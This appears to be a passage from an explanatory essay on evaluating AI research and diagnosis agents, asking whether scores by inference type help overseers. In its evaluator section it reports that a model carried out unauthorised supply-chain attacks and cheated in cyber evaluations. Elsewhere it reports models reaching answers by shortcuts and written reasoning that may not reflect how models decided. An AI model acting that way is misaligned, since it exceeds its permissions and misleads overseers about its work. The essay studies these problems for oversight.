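Averaging the two families within each type of inference would put abduction ahead of induction on single questions, 40 to 27, but behind it on three-stage campaigns, 40 to 77. An overseer who relied on either average could badly misjudge how Flash would do on a particular family.

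Flash's collapse on group testing also has little to do with inference type. In the longest campaigns, the agent can no longer see older results and has to keep its own notes. GPT-6.1 Sol, a stronger model, had similar trouble when Lorup tried even longer campaigns. In 29 of 32 failures, it wrote fewer notes than its notebook could hold. Better notes would be a more obvious remedy than help with any one type of inference.

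The reasoning budget also affected performance. Flash reached its limit of 16,384 tokens on 27 per cent of its decisions in the harder problems. On a set of 84 problems, it solved 32 with that limit and 57 with greater reasoning effort and a much higher limit. Sol solved 71, and a scripted solver solved 79.

Sol had one apparent weakness in induction. On three difficulty levels of rule induction, it solved 19 of 48 problems, while the scripted solver solved 42. But Sol solved all 16 problems at two especially hard levels of hidden law, so it wasn't weak at finding rules in general.

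### Whether agents change their minds

Recovery depends on agents giving up proposed causes that the evidence has refuted. The models in AbductionBench rarely gave up a first hypothesis, and research agents have a similar problem. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks in eight scientific domains, from running molecular simulations to identifying unknown ions in a solution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled the hypotheses, tests, evidence and changes of belief in a sample of the agents' written records.

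Agents gathered evidence and carried on without using it in 68 per cent of these records, and revised a belief because evidence had refuted it in only 26 per cent. The 26 per cent is a share of all records, including any in which the agent never met contrary evidence, so agents may have revised more often when they did meet it. The models tested (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) are also well behind the best models of late 2026.

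Ríos-García and colleagues also started some agents partway through an earlier successful attempt. On routine workflows, one or two correct steps from that attempt were enough to improve results. On tasks that required agents to form and test hypotheses, results improved only when agents were given nearly all of the earlier attempt. So an overseer who corrects the first step of such a task can't assume that the agent will get the rest right.

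Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested revision more directly on newer models. They took 18 biology questions that agents could answer from data about individual cells, then edited the data to remove the evidence for the original answer or to support a different one. Agents based on three Claude models were 95 per cent accurate with the original data. When the edited data supported a different answer, the agents gave that answer in 61 per cent of runs and kept the original in 30 per cent.

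Prior knowledge seems to be an important reason why agents kept their original answers when the evidence was reversed. The Claude agents were 83 per cent accurate with no data. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with codes in ten tasks, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58 to 93 per cent. The tasks required the same inferences either way, so an overseer would learn more from separate scores for familiar and unfamiliar names than from a score for induction. Most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict, so they don't show the distrust that a biologist might reasonably have of data that contradict well-established facts.

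Developers can build belief revision into an agent's procedure. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that only planned its work proposed and tested hypotheses, but never stated a belief and updated it. It did so under a protocol that linked beliefs to evidence. *EvoSCM* (2026) has agents interpret evidence abductively, then check their revised hypotheses deductively against everything found so far. The records of an agent designed this way already separate some types of inference, so nobody has to label them afterwards.

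### Right answers from flawed reasoning

An end-to-end test counts a right answer as a success even if the agent reached it by bad reasoning. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) measured how often this happens in three small models, using mathematics problems, science questions and questions that require combining several facts. Three larger models graded each written step as right (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0). Advani called a solution flawed if its average score was below 0.8, and found that 50 to 69 per cent of correct answers, depending on the model, had flawed reasoning.

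In Advani's example, a model asked for 15 per cent of 80 multiplies 80 by 0.2 and writes 12. That is the correct answer, but 80 times 0.2 is 16, so two mistakes have cancelled out.

The rule's result depends partly on the length of the solution. A solution with one wrong step out of four averages 0.75 and counts as flawed, but one wrong step out of ten gives 0.9, even if the mistake is just as serious. The kinds of mistake also matter for premise 6. Without special help, about 60 per cent of the models' flawed steps were errors in calculation or applying facts, 25 per cent contained invented information and only 14 per cent were invalid inferences. A low deductive score could therefore have several causes with different remedies.

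Larger models also take shortcuts on hard problems. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, examined 3,528 solutions by eleven models to difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Depending on the model, 8.2 to 44.1 per cent of correct answers came from searching or guessing instead of the reasoning the problem was meant to test. Some shortcuts replaced one type of inference with another. For example, a model might generalise from a few cases instead of proving a claim, or propose a plausible answer and check it against only some of the conditions. A score meant to measure deduction can therefore include credit for induction and abduction.

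These rates are uncertain, because the panel of models used to detect shortcuts missed 39 per cent of those experts had identified and wrongly flagged 17 per cent of sound solutions. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but with those error rates the panel would overstate any true rate below about 30 per cent. It flagged only 2.2 per cent of solutions to easy problems, so its false-positive rate is evidently lower there.

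A shortcut also isn't always a reason to distrust an answer. One problem asked for six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. The model estimated their size from the number's sixth root and searched nearby until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory. But every whole number above 1 has only one set of prime factors, so the match proves the answer is right, and an overseer who needs the primes can accept it.

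### How far to trust written reasoning

These studies of flawed reasoning rely on what models write, which may not show how they reached their answers. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) cites earlier findings that garbled chains of thought can still help models, and that meaningless filler can substitute for them on some tasks. Models can also reason without writing any words.

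Zhang and Li give a more general reason for caution. Two agents can run the same analysis, write the same explanation and give the same answer, even though only one of them would change its answer if the data changed. An overseer can't tell them apart from the record of that single run, so the overseer has to change the data and run both agents again.

Written reasoning can still expose problems. In one run, Zhang and Li had deleted a gene called PECAM1 from the data. The agent noted that the gene was missing but chose it anyway as the only option left. The benchmark gave the answer full marks, although anyone reading the agent's reasoning could see that it had reached the answer by elimination.

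After Zhang and Li reversed the evidence, agents reported full support from the data in 84 per cent of the runs where they followed the new evidence, but in only 13 per cent of those where they kept the original answer. An overseer can therefore use these reports to decide which runs to investigate, but shouldn't treat a convincing report as proof that the agent used the evidence.

### Failure types that led to a repair

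*Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) contains the clearest example of a breakdown that changed an agent's design. Lu, Fang and colleagues tested nine agent programs on 500 faults in a system of many small services, and also ran one program with a second model. The best combination of program and model named the faulty service in 90 per cent of cases.

The agents also had to map how each fault spread. Even when they named the right service, the links they drew between affected services had an average F1 score of at most 0.67 out of 1. These errors may not matter to an engineer who only needs to restart the faulty service, but one who wants to stop faults from spreading needs accurate links.

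Lu and colleagues then classified the mistakes in 154 failed runs of one program. Their categories describe whether the agent failed to look for important evidence, misread what it found or reasoned without proper support. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent misread what some measurement meant in 86 per cent of failed runs, compared with 62 per cent with Qwen3.5-Plus. With Qwen, it failed to check the right measurements for a particular service in 64 per cent of failed runs, compared with 34 per cent with Sonnet. An agent that never looks at memory use may miss a memory fault however good it is at abduction.

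The researchers used these categories to design two additions. One shows the agent what data are available before it starts, and the other makes it review its plan and its draft answer. Together, they raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points in each of the 14 combinations of program, model and benchmark tested. In a repeated test of one combination, each addition alone raised accuracy by just over 4 points, and the two together raised it by 9. The additions also made the agent do more work, but the one that required more computation raised accuracy slightly less, so extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the improvement.

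This supports the general idea behind premise 6, since knowing how agents failed helped the researchers build better ones. But they sorted failures by how the agents handled evidence, and the study doesn't show that sorting by inference type would have worked as well. Failure labels can also be unreliable, although two of the researchers assigned identical sets of labels to 93.5 per cent of the failed runs.

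Lu and colleagues also found that the pattern of failures changed more when they swapped the program around the model than when they swapped the model itself. Ríos-García and colleagues found that the surrounding program had little effect, but they compared only two programs, which differed mainly in how the model issued commands. An overseer should therefore be cautious about applying a language model's subscores to an agent built around it.

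### What evaluators report

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes short summaries of its evaluations. Those from 2026 report results by area of risk, by the length of task a model can complete, or by whether the model finished a multi-step attack. None mentions deduction, induction, abduction or analogy. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) covers areas including cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour and safeguards.

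METR, a nonprofit evaluator, is best known for measuring the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time. Developers publish system cards that describe their tests of a new model, and these cards have usually grouped results by benchmark and area of risk.

Scores by inference type would probably not have changed the most important decisions based on AISI's results. AISI found that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated cyber-attacks from start to finish. Someone deciding how to restrict access to the model needs to know that it can do this, and a low abduction score wouldn't make the attack less dangerous.

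If a model failed only because it couldn't work out why one step of an attack hadn't worked, it might succeed with a little human help. Separate scores for each type of inference could hint at this, but an evaluator could test it more directly by supplying the missing explanation and letting the model continue.

AISI also found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it depends on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. It found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities. A model can reason well and still do something its overseer has forbidden, so limiting its permissions is a better response to such behaviour than helping it reason.

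Scores by inference type might have more effect on how people review an agent's work. AISI has released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide what to examine closely. If an agent often proposes wrong causes, a reviewer could start by checking the points where it settles on a cause. The evaluations discussed here don't show anyone using inference types this way.

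### Testing the whole job

End-to-end testing measures whether the agent gets the job done, which is usually what an overseer cares about most. It needs no labels for inference types, and its results reflect any recovery from mistakes and any checks around the agent.

*KRCA* (2026) describes a diagnosis system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that handled more than 2,000 alerts a day. Over about six months, engineers worked out the causes of 483 emergency incidents, and the system had correctly named both the faulty service and the type of failure in 82 per cent of them. Before the system was introduced, finding a cause took about 52 minutes on average. Based on this evidence, a manager could reasonably decide to use the system without knowing how good it was at each type of inference.

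The failures also had causes that scores by inference type wouldn't show. For example, some services didn't record whether they were available, so the system stopped searching too early. Kuaishou could fix that by collecting the missing measurements.

However, an end-to-end test can count a job as a success before anyone discovers its mistakes, as with the nightly restarts that lost payments. The test also takes a long time if serious incidents happen only a few times a year, and a new model or checker may require another test. A company can get results sooner by planting faults in a copy of its own system.

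The company can then score each step separately by giving the agent the logs and asking for the cause, or by giving it the correct cause and asking for a test. This would show the difference between agents A and B. The company also wouldn't have to assume that a score for abductive inference on a set of mystery stories applies to its payment servers.
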